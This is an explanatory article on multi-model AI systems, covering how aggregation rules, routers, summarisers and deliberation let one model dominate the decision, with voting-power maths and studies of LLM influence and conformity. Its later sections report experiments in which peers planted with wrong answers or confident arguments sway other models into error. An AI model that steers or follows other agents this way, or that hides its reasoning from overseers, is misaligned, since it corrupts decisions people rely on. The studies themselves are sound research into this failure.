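# Keeping one component of a multi-model AI system from dominating its decisions

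## Systems made of several models, and what a balance layer does

A multi-model AI system uses several AI models on one question and turns their outputs into a single decision. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. The usual reason for using several is reliability. *Multi-Model Decision-Maker*, a design pattern catalogued by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, notes that a model's performance varies with the context and proposes using different models for the same task or for a single decision.

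A component is any model or reasoning module that contributes to the joint decision, and the aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the components' outputs into one decision. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates ensembles, in which all models handle the user's question with equal status, from collaborations, in which each model has its own role. Even models with equal status can have unequal influence. In either kind of system, one component can become dominant, meaning that it settles the outcome almost regardless of the others' outputs.

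Suppose a company receives a large invoice and must decide whether to pay it. Five components, A to E, each examine the invoice, the supplier's history and the bank details. A is the strongest model, having been right more often on past cases than any other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores favour paying, A gives this invoice 0.2, B and D give it 0.6, and C and E give it 0.7. Four of the five scores favour paying but A's is clearly against it, so the decision depends on how the system combines them.

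### Five ways to reach one decision

The simplest way is a vote. Each component answers separately, and the most frequent answer becomes the decision. Here release wins four to one, and the vote ignores A's better record. A practical difficulty with language models is that someone has to define when two answers are the same. "Release" and "release once the supplier confirms the account number" could count as one answer or two. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) names this as the main drawback of majority voting.

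A weighted average uses more of the information. Each component returns a number, the aggregation rule multiplies it by that component's weight, and the decision depends on the sum. Suppose the weights add up to one and the company pays whenever the total exceeds 0.5. With equal weights of 0.2, the total is 0.56, so the company pays. If A has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.15 each, the total falls to 0.47 and the company holds the payment, although no component's output has changed.

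Some systems average at a much finer grain. Chen and colleagues describe methods in which several language models write one answer together. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system averages these probabilities, chooses a token, and gives it to all the models for the next step. Models that split text into different tokens first need a common vocabulary. In one of these methods, the weights change from token to token according to how well each model predicts the text, so a component's influence can vary greatly from one sentence to the next.

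A router, by contrast, picks a model before any of them has answered. Some routers are trained on records of which answers were satisfactory, others on pairs in which one model's answer beat another's. Microsoft sells a router as part of its Foundry service. It is a small machine-learning model, not a language model, that analyses each prompt, estimates which model in the pool will do best and forwards the prompt to it. Customers can set it to favour cost, quality or a balance of the two. According to Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026), it chooses among 28 models. A router that favoured quality would probably send the payment file to A, and B to E would never receive it. The chosen model therefore has complete control over a single decision, and any balance can exist only across many decisions, in how often each model gets the work.

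In deliberation, the components read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over several rounds, before a final vote. In MassGen, an open framework for such systems, every component works on the full problem, criticises and builds on the others' work, and then votes on the best answer. It is unclear whether the discussion helps. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave seven sets of test questions to five copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. A single copy averaged 72.1% correct, and a majority vote among the five without discussion reached 76.9%. Two rounds of discussion before the vote gave 73.8%, and five rounds gave 70.5%. With a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the methods ranked in the same order, except that five rounds of discussion still beat a single copy.

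Their explanation is a mathematical model in which each component holds some degree of belief in every possible answer, and reading an answer increases its belief in that answer. If the peers are no better informed than the reader, reading their answers shifts the reader's belief at random, and its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same. Such a process is called a martingale. However, the main experiments used copies of one model, whereas in the payment panel A's answers carry more information than B's. The models were also weak by the standards of 2026, although Choi and colleagues found that voting accounted for most of the gain with a larger model too.

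The type of question also matters. *Voting or Consensus* (2025) compared ways of ending a discussion and found that rules requiring agreement improved results on knowledge questions by 2.8%, while voting rules improved them on reasoning tasks by 13.2%. Probably no single aggregation rule is best for all purposes.

The last arrangement puts one component above the rest. An orchestrator decides which models to call and assigns them work. A summariser reads the finished answers and writes the final one. Many systems do both. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* is a commercial orchestrator that assembles a team from a pool of models for each task, though customers see it as one model. Sakana AI describes the orchestrator as a small language model that can also learn to call itself. OpenRouter's *Fusion*, released in June 2026, is closer to a pure summariser. It sends a prompt to a panel of models in parallel,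 and a judge model sorts the replies into points of consensus, contradictions, unique insights and blind spots before writing the answer. In the multi-agent version of Grok, still in beta, 4 or 16 agents discuss a query and a leader agent presents the result, according to SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*.

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) calls the summarising model the "sole decision authority". This model receives every candidate answer together with the original material, checks the answers against each other, strengthens what they agree on and discards outliers. On the payment panel, where A is the outlier, a summariser with those instructions might drop the one warning that mattered or side with A against the other four, and a vote count would not record either choice.

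### Where a balance layer can act

A balance layer is the part of a system that limits how far any one component can determine the outcome. It can be a separate program or a single line in the aggregation rule. Microsoft and Sakana AI both let customers exclude models from the pool, but this is not a balance layer because it doesn't determine how much each remaining model counts.

A running system can intervene earliest at the input. Bandara and colleagues send every model the same prompt and background material, and no model sees another's answer while it works. In the payment case, B to E therefore give their verdicts before A's can reach them. This protection depends on the shared material. If A had prepared the invoice summary that the other four read, its view would have reached them anyway.

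During deliberation, a balance layer can change how messages pass between components. Choi and colleagues tested three patterns: every component reads all the others, each reads only some of them, or a central component collects the answers and writes the updated version for each round. After two rounds, the sparse pattern did about as well as the full one, scoring 73.3% against 73.8% for Qwen and 69.9% against 69.3% for Llama. Researchers introduced the sparse pattern to save computation, but it also limits how many others each component can influence directly. The central pattern did worst, at 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama, below what one copy of the same model achieved alone. A much stronger central model might do better, but the result is evidence against the idea that adding a coordinator is enough to improve a group.

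The final tally is the most familiar place for a limit, because each model's influence is already a number there. Suppose the company caps every weight at 0.25. A's weight drops from 0.4 to 0.25, the other four rise to 0.1875 each, and the total climbs from 0.47 to about 0.54, so the payment goes out. As intended, A can no longer block a payment that the other four mildly favor. But if the invoice is a fraud that only A detected, the company loses the money because of the cap.

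Designers can also act earlier still, during training. In *AgentCDM*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues criticize systems in which one model reads all the answers and decides, an arrangement they call "dictatorial". They keep the single decider but train it to follow a procedure from intelligence analysis. The decider lists the competing answers, compares each piece of evidence with each answer, and prefers the answer with the least evidence against it. The first stage of training rewards it for a correct answer, the right format and following the procedure. The second stage gradually removes the detailed instructions. Across three sets of multiple-choice questions, the method averaged 77.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for a decider that received the same kind of answers and was simply asked for a verdict. Six voting rules scored between 65.8% and 66.0%.

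On the hardest of the three tests, the trained decider scored 61.8% when it worked from the answers of Mistral-7B, which scored 32.5% alone. With answers from the much stronger GPT-4, the score rose only from 69.0% to 71.0%. Since the decider nearly doubled Mistral-7B's score, it presumably worked out many of the answers itself. This kind of training makes the decider more careful, but it may well leave the other models with less influence. To count as a balance layer in the full sense, training would have to act directly on the shares of influence, for instance by rewarding a router for spreading the work.

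### A proposal with four consulted roles

*Coordinated, heterogeneous model composition under a shared governance and audit layer* (Walker, 2025) proposes building balance into the division of labour by splitting reasoning into four independent roles called Wisdom, Foresight, Empathy and Precision. The roles exchange messages over a common channel. Under a protocol called Consult-Before-Execute, the system cannot give any output or use any tool until it has checked the matter from several perspectives, looked for drift in the modules' behaviour and arbitrated any ethical conflicts. It then records a trust score, which combines measures of fairness, logic and uncertainty, for later audit.

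Walker's design includes technical specifications, data formats and rules for containing failures, but it has not been tested, so how it would decide real cases is unknown. It also has a gap that testing alone would not close, because a duty to consult guarantees that every role is heard but does not set how much each answer counts. The payment system could ask all five components and then do whatever A recommends. In Walker's scheme, preventing one component from dominating therefore depends on the arbitration step and on whichever component carries it out.

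Separate roles are already common, though without the duty to consult. OpenAI gives developers an example in which three agents review a change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests, and the system reconciles their findings into a single review. A plain vote is awkward with such roles, because a security flaw still matters when the two reviewers checking for other things don't report it.

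### What designers want at once

Designers of a balance layer want no dominance, good decisions, speed and no hidden centre. The first two goals conflict when one component is better than the rest. The company does not want A to release or block large payments regardless of what B to E have found, yet A is the component most likely to be right. *OrchSLM* (2026), a study of how small language models work together, frames the design problem in the same way, as a question of when individual authority should prevail and when a system should trust agreement. It adds that models can agree and still be wrong, and that an expert model is not always correct.

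A system generally answers faster with fewer components and fewer rounds. SpaceXSI warns that its 16-agent setting uses significantly more tokens than the 4-agent one and takes longer to answer. OpenRouter charges for every member of the panel plus the judge. A router avoids most of this expense because only one model answers, but that also means there is no second opinion on the invoice. The extra minutes hardly matter for a payment that can wait until tomorrow, but they would for a card transaction at a till.

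The demand for no concealed centre applies to the balance layer itself. Whoever sets the weights, picks the model or writes the summary can steer the outcome while every component appears to contribute. Existing products differ considerably in how much of this a user can check. Microsoft's router names the model that handled each request. Its Model Council, an early-access feature, runs GPT and Claude models on the same research question, keeps both full reports, adds a summary of where they agree and diverge, and leaves the choice to the user. The multi-agent Grok returns only the leader's answer and tool calls by default. The other agents' reasoning stays encrypted, so a company that used Grok for the payment would see the decision but not whether four of the five had advised against it.

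## What it means for one component to dominate

The aggregation rule gives A a weight of 0.4 on the payment panel, but this weight is a poor guide to how many cases A settles. A component with a weight of 0.4 may settle nearly every case, or none if a single other component holds the remaining 0.6.

Voting power is closer to what people usually mean by dominance. It is how often a component's vote decides the result, across all possible combinations of the other components' votes. Influence share is the fraction of the outcome that traces back to the view a component held before reading any other answer. A dictator, in the economist Kenneth Arrow's sense, is a member whose preference prevails in every case the rule might face. A component can score high on one of these measures and low on another, so it matters which one a balance layer is supposed to limit.

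### Weight and voting power

Lionel Penrose devised the standard measure of voting power in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf devised it independently in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) describe the method in *A Priori Voting Power*. A member's Penrose measure is the fraction of all possible combinations of the other members' yes and no votes in which changing that member's vote would change the result. Dividing it by the sum of all the members' measures gives the Banzhaf index, which is the member's share of the total voting power.

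Suppose components A to E each vote yes or no on releasing a payment, and the company pays if the yes votes carry more than half the weight. A has 40% of the weight and the others have 15% each. The other four can vote in 16 ways. A's vote makes no difference if all four vote no, because 40% is not enough to release the payment, or if all four vote yes, because they already have 60%. In the remaining 14 combinations, A's vote decides the outcome. B's vote decides it in only two of 16, when A votes one way and C, D and E all vote the other way. The same is true for C, D and E, so the five components have 14 + 8 = 22 decisive votes in total. A's Banzhaf index is its share of these, 14/22 or 64%. Repeating the count for other weights gives the following results.

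| A's weight | Weight of each other component | Combinations (of 16) in which A's vote decides | Combinations (of 16) in which B's vote decides | A's share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 15 | 1 | 79% |
| 40% | 15% | 14 | 2 | 64% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 1% | 24.75% | 6 | 6 | 20% |

A component's voting power changes in jumps as its weight changes. A has the same voting power at any weight between a third and a half, so cutting its weight from 45% to 35% has no effect. Cutting it from 35% to 30% removes more than half of the combinations in which A's vote decides the outcome. Below a third, any three of the five components form a majority, so A has the same voting power as each of the others, even at a weight of 1%.

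These figures hold only for yes-or-no votes, and almost all of the theory is limited to such votes. When the panel averaged scores instead, every change in weight changed the total, and A's 40% was enough to hold an invoice that the other four would have released in a yes-or-no vote. This happened because A's score was the furthest from the threshold, and extreme scores have more influence on an average.

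The Banzhaf index can also mislead because it measures only a member's share of the voting power. At a weight of 50%, A has 79% of the voting power, but its vote decides the outcome in 94% of the combinations, and the second figure is more useful for judging dominance. Felsenthal and Machover warn against using the index to compare members under different rules. In a group of three equal members, each has a third of the voting power whether the group needs a majority or unanimity. But a member's vote decides the outcome in half of the combinations under majority rule and a quarter under unanimity.

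In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. With 50% of the weight, A can prevent every payment, because the other four together never exceed half. Its power to initiate is slightly smaller. The five components can vote in 17 ways that leave a payment on hold, and in 15 of them A could release it by changing its vote. A payment system probably needs both figures, because wrongly releasing a payment may lose the money permanently, while wrongly holding one only delays it.

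The best-known example of a voter with weight but no power is Luxembourg in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, about 6% of the total. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

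That is true of the voting rule that applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that other decisions also needed the support of four of the six states, so France, Germany and Italy could reach 12 votes and still need a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Many Council decisions also required unanimity until December 1965, according to CVCE (2006), a documentation centre on European integration, and Luxembourg could block any of those.

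All of these counts assume that every member votes independently and at random. Felsenthal and Machover defend this assumption by arguing that the measure is meant to capture only what the rule itself gives each member. They compare it to equality before the law, which does not make people equally successful. But independence is a strong assumption for language models. If A has 30% of the weight, and B and C are copies of one model that always vote alike, then B and C act as a single voter with 35%. Counting them as one voter gives the pair half of the voting power and leaves A with a sixth, although no weight has changed. Voting as a bloc could also have helped Luxembourg. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates that Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands would each have had the same voting power if they had settled a common position by majority and voted as a bloc.

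### Dictators in Arrow's sense

Arrow studied rules that combine several people's rankings of some options into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his definition of a dictator as someone whose strict preferences between options all carry over to the group's ranking, for every combination of preferences that the rule has to handle. The other people can affect the group's ranking only where the dictator is indifferent between options.

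Being a dictator is an all-or-nothing property. A is a dictator with 60% of the weight but not with 50%, because it then cannot release a payment that the other four all oppose. Its vote still decides the outcome in 15 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four votes, yet a safety check that tests only for dictators would approve this system. Dominance covers both cases because it requires only near-complete control.

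Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no rule can satisfy all five of these conditions. The rule must accept any combination of rankings, always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's preferences between those two, and have no dictator. Majority voting can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose one component prefers paying an invoice, then holding it, then rejecting it. A second prefers holding, then rejecting, then paying, and a third prefers rejecting, then paying, then holding. Majorities then favour paying over holding, holding over rejecting, and rejecting over paying, so the group has no best option.

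A panel can avoid having a dictator. With only two options, to pay or to hold, majority voting meets all five conditions. The theorem also covers only rankings, not scores, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes graded inputs as a way to escape it. If a designer adds a third option and collects only rankings, the theorem applies, and the designer has to give up one of the other four conditions to avoid a dictator. Most would presumably do so.

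### Influence during deliberation

Voting power is calculated from the final votes, regardless of how the components arrived at them. In a system with deliberation, A's answer can change the other four components' answers before the vote. A model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, originally for discussions among people, can measure this influence. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies it to groups of language models.

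Each component i has a view bᵢ(t) after round t. The view can be a single score or a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The next round's view is

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

In every round, the first term pulls the component back towards its initial view sᵢ. The strength of this pull, γᵢ, is between 0 and 1 and is the component's stubbornness. The second term carries over part of the component's view from the previous round, and αᵢ sets how much. The third brings in the views it has read from the other components, weighted by wᵢⱼ, the attention that component i pays to component j. These weights add up to one across the other components. The three terms' coefficients also add up to one, so every new view is a weighted average of old ones.

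Suppose B has a stubbornness of 0.2, carries nothing over from the previous round, and weights the other four equally. Its initial score for the invoice is 0.6 and the average of the others is 0.55. After one round its score is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.56.

To find where the discussion ends, write all the components' views as one list b and their initial views as a list s. Let Γ be the matrix with the stubbornness values on its diagonal, and collect everything that multiplies the previous round's views into a matrix H. The update is then b(t+1) = Γs + Hb(t). Once the views stop changing, b* = Γs + Hb*, which rearranges to

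b* = (I − H)⁻¹Γs,

where I is the identity matrix. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, give this compact form and the condition for it, which is that the effect of applying H again and again must die away. That happens if every component either has some stubbornness or hears, directly or through others, from one that does.

No entry of the matrix (I − H)⁻¹Γ is negative, because (I − H)⁻¹ is the sum I + H + H² + ..., in which each further power of H carries the initial views through one more round of reading. Each row adds up to one. This is easy to see from the case in which all components start with the same view, since averaging identical views changes nothing. Every final view is therefore a weighted average of the initial views. If the system then averages the final views, the outcome is

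μ = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + ... + rₙsₙ,

with coefficients rᵢ that are never negative and add up to one. Abedini and colleagues read rᵢ as component i's "share" of the outcome, and this is its influence share. Research on social networks has a similar quantity, influence centrality, which *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024) describes as each member's contribution to the final opinions.

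Now suppose A never moves from 0.2 (a stubbornness of 1), while C, D and E behave like B. The average score of B to E starts at 0.65, falls to 0.56 after one round and 0.51 after two, and settles at 0.425. The average of the whole panel falls from 0.56 to 0.38, so the company holds the payment. Solving the equation gives A an influence share of 60% and each of the others 10%, although all five have equal weights and 20% of the voting power each. By the end every score is below 0.5, so the panel would vote unanimously against paying, and nobody could tell from the record that most of the agreement came from A.

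If B to E had no stubbornness, they would end up at exactly 0.2 and A's influence share would be 100%. The next section covers what makes a real model resist or yield to influence.

### How far the shares can be trusted

Influence shares are only as reliable as the model used to calculate them. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have supported the Friedkin-Johnsen model for small and medium-sized groups of people. Abedini and colleagues tested it on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Groups of four, six or eight components discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and in each round every component stated a probability for each answer. The questions came from two sets of 100, one on common sense and one on choosing software tools. The components exchanged ordinary text without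 being given the model's equation, and the researchers fitted its parameters afterwards.

The equation accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation in the stated views, depending on the language model and the set of questions. A flexible equation can fit almost any data after the fact, so the researchers also fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three. It still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation. The fit was worst for the smallest of the six language models, a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

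However, Bause and colleagues found that the parameters vary with the question, so the same panel can have different influence shares on different invoices. A share measured on one case is weak evidence about the next, so an audit would need to look at many cases and report the spread as well as the average.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, raise a more basic objection. If every view is a weighted average of earlier ones, no view can leave the range in which the group began. A group whose initial scores lie between 0.2 and 0.7, for example, cannot end at 0.8. Pokharel and Dantu ran 30 discussions with each of three models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. In each discussion, three copies of the same model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms over five rounds, and each copy read the answers of one other copy. At least one copy's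 probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial value in 77% of the discussions with Llama, 23% with Qwen and 27% with gpt-oss. In one Llama discussion, the probability of COVID went from 0.60 to 0.93.

Pokharel and Dantu also report a much worse fit for the Friedkin-Johnsen model. It explained 30% to 37% of the variation in the runs they fitted it to, but only 4% to 12% in other runs. The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Pokharel and Dantu measured how well the model explains changes from one round to the next, whereas Abedini and colleagues measured how well it explains the views themselves. Explaining the views is easier because they often barely move late in a discussion, so even a forecast of no change would do well. Each of Abedini and colleagues' groups also contained one component instructed to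 keep defending a wrong answer, which probably suits a model built around stubbornness.

Pokharel and Dantu's explanation is that each component has a hidden anchor, an underlying belief that its first answer does not fully express and that keeps influencing its later ones. Adding anchors raised the variation explained in unseen runs to 44% for Llama, but it brought no improvement for Qwen and made the predictions for gpt-oss much worse. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one model and that they inferred the anchors from the answers instead of finding them inside the model. The case for anchors is therefore weak so far, but the departures from the initial range are direct observations and don't depend on this explanation.

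Even if anchors are real, much of the mathematics still applies. The general version of the model in the *Tutorial* already allows the view that pulls a person back to differ from the person's first stated opinion. The outcome is then still a weighted average, but of anchors rather than of first opinions. That makes it harder for the company to measure, because a system can log a component's first answer but can only estimate its anchor.

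Leaving the initial range can be justified. If two components start from even odds and each reaches 60% for fraud from independent evidence, combining that evidence should bring them to 69%. This cannot explain the diagnosis experiment, because identical models received identical symptoms and so had no independent evidence to combine. The Llama groups moved the most and were right least often, in 43% of discussions, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

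Models can distort views when they pass them on in words, which can affect the outcome in ways that no component's initial view explains. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured these distortions. Two GPT models made views more extreme in both directions, Llama-4-Scout shifted them all downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified the negative ones. In groups with no attachment to their initial views, the distortions built up into a confident and wrong consensus, where undistorted exchange would have ended at 0.50. Stubborn groups stayed much closer to the expected result. Some stubbornness may therefore be worth having, even though it is also what lets a single component dominate the others.

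For these reasons, an influence share should come with a remainder, the part of the outcome that the initial views don't explain. Abedini and colleagues define an attacker's share as the sensitivity of the outcome to the attacker's initial view. The company could estimate this more directly by replacing A's first answer with a different one, rerunning the discussion and recording how far the result moves. This would take several runs, because language models vary from one run to the next, but it wouldn't require assuming that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is right.

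### Hard cases

Suppose the company draws one of the five components by lot for each invoice and does whatever that component recommends. Before the draw, A's vote has a one in five chance of deciding. Under a majority vote with equal weights, it would decide in 37.5% of the combinations. A's Banzhaf index is 20% in both cases because both rules treat the components equally, so again the index doesn't show that each component has less power under the lottery. The lottery also lets one component alone decide each invoice, although no component is a dictator of the rule as a whole.

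When a lottery picks one component to decide each invoice, whether to call this dominance depends on how many decisions are at stake. Across a thousand small invoices, no component dominates. But if one invoice is large enough to ruin the company, a single component decides it, and it helps little that another could have been picked. A lottery that only breaks ties carries much less of this risk. A router also gives each invoice to one component, but without guaranteeing the components equal chances.

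A component that always wins because it is always right does not necessarily dominate. Suppose all five components have equal weights, A is right about every invoice, and so are at least two of the others. The decision will always match A's vote, but A does not dominate, because the decision would often have been the same without it. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a member's success, which is how often the result goes its way, from its decisiveness. A's perfect record is success in this sense. Even Luxembourg, which had no power, was on the winning side in half of all possible votes.

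Now suppose the company has given A 60% of the weight because of that record. A may well deserve the weight, but it dominates because the other four votes can no longer change a decision. The two systems make the same decisions until A makes its first mistake, which the other four could outvote in the first system but not in the second.

The distinction is even harder to see when the components deliberate. If B to E adopt A's view after checking its reasons, A's influence share is as high as if they had deferred to it without checking. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to plant an error in A's first answer and see whether the others adopted it.

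The last case is a component that always votes with the majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-member committee in which one member, Zelig, has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. Two of the three rankings are therefore always identical, so Zelig always wins under majority voting. This makes him a dictator by Arrow's definition, although he only follows. The entry concludes that a dictator in this technical sense need not be undemocratic. But the person next to Zelig effectively has two of the three votes and settles everything at that meeting, so Arrow's definition identifies the wrong person as dominant.

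Statistics on past decisions can mislead in the same way. *The Prediction value* (2013) proposes measuring a member's importance by how much the expected result changes when that member's vote is known. Zelig would get the highest possible value. So would a member with no formal voting power whose early support reliably brought the others along, which the paper describes as arguably a real source of power. If the company's log shows that A agreed with 98% of the final decisions, A may dominate the panel, be accurate, or copy the others. Changing A's first answer and rerunning the discussion would help distinguish these cases, because the outcome would hardly change if A only follows the others.

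## How one model comes to dominate the others in discussion

Even when all five votes on the payment panel count equally, A can decide most invoices if the others adopt its view in discussion. Several recent experiments measure what leads language models to follow a peer. In some settings, models are more likely to adopt an answer when a confident or capable peer gives it, or when more peers support it, and this can spread wrong answers as well as right ones.

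### Confidence and stubbornness

Bause and colleagues ran five-round discussions among five components, each of which read all the others' answers. The components in a discussion were all copies of one model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or Qwen2.5 with 14 or 72 billion parameters. In most runs, each copy received a different prompt that gave it a role (such as doctor or careless student), a field of expertise, or a style (such as concise or emotional). The copies answered multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge, social bias and common sense.

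For each question, the researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the discussion, calculated the influence shares and divided each by the largest share in the group. They measured a component's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers before the discussion. With k possible answers and probabilities p₁ to pₖ, confidence is

C = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + ... + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

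A component's confidence equals 1 if it puts all its probability on one answer and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly across the answers. Relative confidence is a component's confidence divided by that of the second most confident component.

Using these and similar measures, a statistical model explained about 70% of the variation in influence in test data and predicted with 90% accuracy whether a component would be the most influential in its group. Always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time, because only one component in five can be the most influential. The measures also included competence, which the researchers knew from the answer key but which would not be available in a working system.

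Relative confidence predicted influence better than confidence alone. This makes sense because influence shares add up to one, so one component's share can rise only if another's falls. Bause and colleagues suggest a formula in which a component's share is proportional to e^(βC), where C is its confidence and β sets how strongly confidence increases influence. Suppose β is 5 and A's confidence stays at 0.9. A's share is 75% if the other four components each have a confidence of 0.4, but only 29% if they each have a confidence of 0.8.

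The components did not explicitly share their initial probabilities, so their confidence presumably showed in how they wrote. The assigned role also affected influence, which suggests that appearing confident matters too. In one discussion, most components began with a wrong answer and the most confident one talked them out of it. The study did not vary a component's confidence while keeping its arguments the same, so these results do not prove that confidence causes influence.

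Confident components were also more stubborn, whether or not they began on the majority's side, and the most stubborn components in a group had the most influence. The link between stubbornness and influence follows from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which a component's initial view keeps re-entering the discussion only through its stubbornness. For five components that pay equal attention to one another and give no weight to their own views from the previous round, component i's share of influence is proportional to γᵢ/(5 − γᵢ), where γᵢ is its stubbornness.

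The groups still tended to end in agreement. Bause and colleagues call this unexpected, because in the Friedkin-Johnsen model two stubborn components with different initial views never fully agree. Both findings make sense if every component is only slightly stubborn but one is more stubborn than the rest. For example, if A's stubbornness is 0.10 and the others' is 0.01, A has an influence share of 72%. When the panel starts from its original scores for the invoice, all five scores are between 0.51 and 0.53 after five rounds, and the company pays. If the discussion continues, the scores move together towards A's. Their average falls below 0.5 in round 11 and settles at 0.33, with hardly any open disagreement.

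An influence share therefore describes where a discussion would end if it went on indefinitely, so it can overstate what a component achieved in five rounds. If no component has any stubbornness, the formula divides zero by zero. Bause and colleagues excluded the 4% of cases that were too close to this for the shares to be reliable.

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measures domination without fitting such an equation. When one component moves closer to another's previous position, the method credits the second component, and gives it more credit if the first gives good reasons for moving. The asymmetry score runs from 0, when all components have equal credit, to 1, when one has all of it. The scale is easy to misread, because if A has 70% of the credit and the other four share the rest equally, the asymmetry is only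 0.36. The method also credits every component that already held the popular view, even if only one persuaded anybody.

### Numbers, ability and length

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a representative, a component that reads five peers' answers and then decides alone. (The section on hidden central control also discusses this role.) Each peer gave an answer and, in the basic version, a one-sentence reason. The researchers instructed some peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the representative was right on economics and psychology questions when it and its peers all ran on the same model.

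| Model | No opposing peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 55.5% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 44.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 65.5% | 51.0% | 35.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 61.5% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 66.0% | 54.5% | 41.5% |

One or two opposing peers had little effect on accuracy, but it dropped once opposing peers formed a majority. With five opposing peers, Gemma was right on 0.5% of questions. Random guessing among the ten options would have scored 10%, so Gemma was evidently copying its peers. The larger Qwen model lost much more accuracy than the smaller one, perhaps because its opponents were better at arguing.

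The instructions probably account for part of the drop. They told the representative to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to combine those responses into one conclusion, so a representative that follows a unanimous group is arguably doing what it was told. But the problem also affected a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, when it answered questions about race and ethnicity with GPT-4o as its opponents. On questions where the text did not settle the answer, so that "unknown" was correct, its accuracy fell from 99% with no opponents to 67% with three and 28% with five. When the text did settle the answer, it still scored 72% against five.

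More capable opponents lowered the representative's score more. A Qwen2.5-7B representative facing three opposing peers scored 29.9% on academic questions when the peers also ran on Qwen2.5-7B and 22.6% when they ran on Qwen2.5-14B. A 14B representative scored 31.3% against 14B peers and 37.4% against 7B peers. The representative was not told which models had written the answers, so the difference presumably came from the arguments.

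There is only weak evidence that models from the same family persuade each other more easily. Ko and colleagues also suggest this effect, because the 7B representative scored lower when misled by Qwen2.5-14B (22.6%) than by GPT-4o (25.2%). However, Gemma 3 12B, which comes from a different family, brought the score down to 22.2%.

The length of an opponent's argument matters on fewer kinds of questions than the study's summary implies. On questions about gender where the text settled the answer, lengthening a single opponent's reason from one sentence to three paragraphs reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9%, and it had a similar effect on questions about race. On academic questions and on choosing software tools, the same change reduced accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

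In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 2,600 debates on topics with no correct answer, such as basic income and the death penalty. After each of three turns, a neutral moderator (always GPT-4o) chose the most persuasive debater. The researchers swapped which side had the advantage, so averaging the two versions largely cancels the moderator's political leanings. The table gives these averages and the result expected if the moderator had picked a debater at random.

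| Debate | Side counted | Turns won | Turns won if the choice were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stronger model against one weaker | Stronger model | 67% | 50% |
| Two against one, equal ability | The pair | 62% to 65% | 67% |
| Two stronger models against one weaker | The pair | 79% | 67% |
| One stronger model against two weaker | Stronger model | 62% | 33% |

Choi, Kim and colleagues conclude that the moderator conforms to the larger side. But in their debates with two debaters against one, the pair won slightly less than two-thirds of the time, the rate expected if the moderator had picked a debater at random. The larger side won more often as it grew to four and then eight debaters against one, but random picking would also produce that increase.

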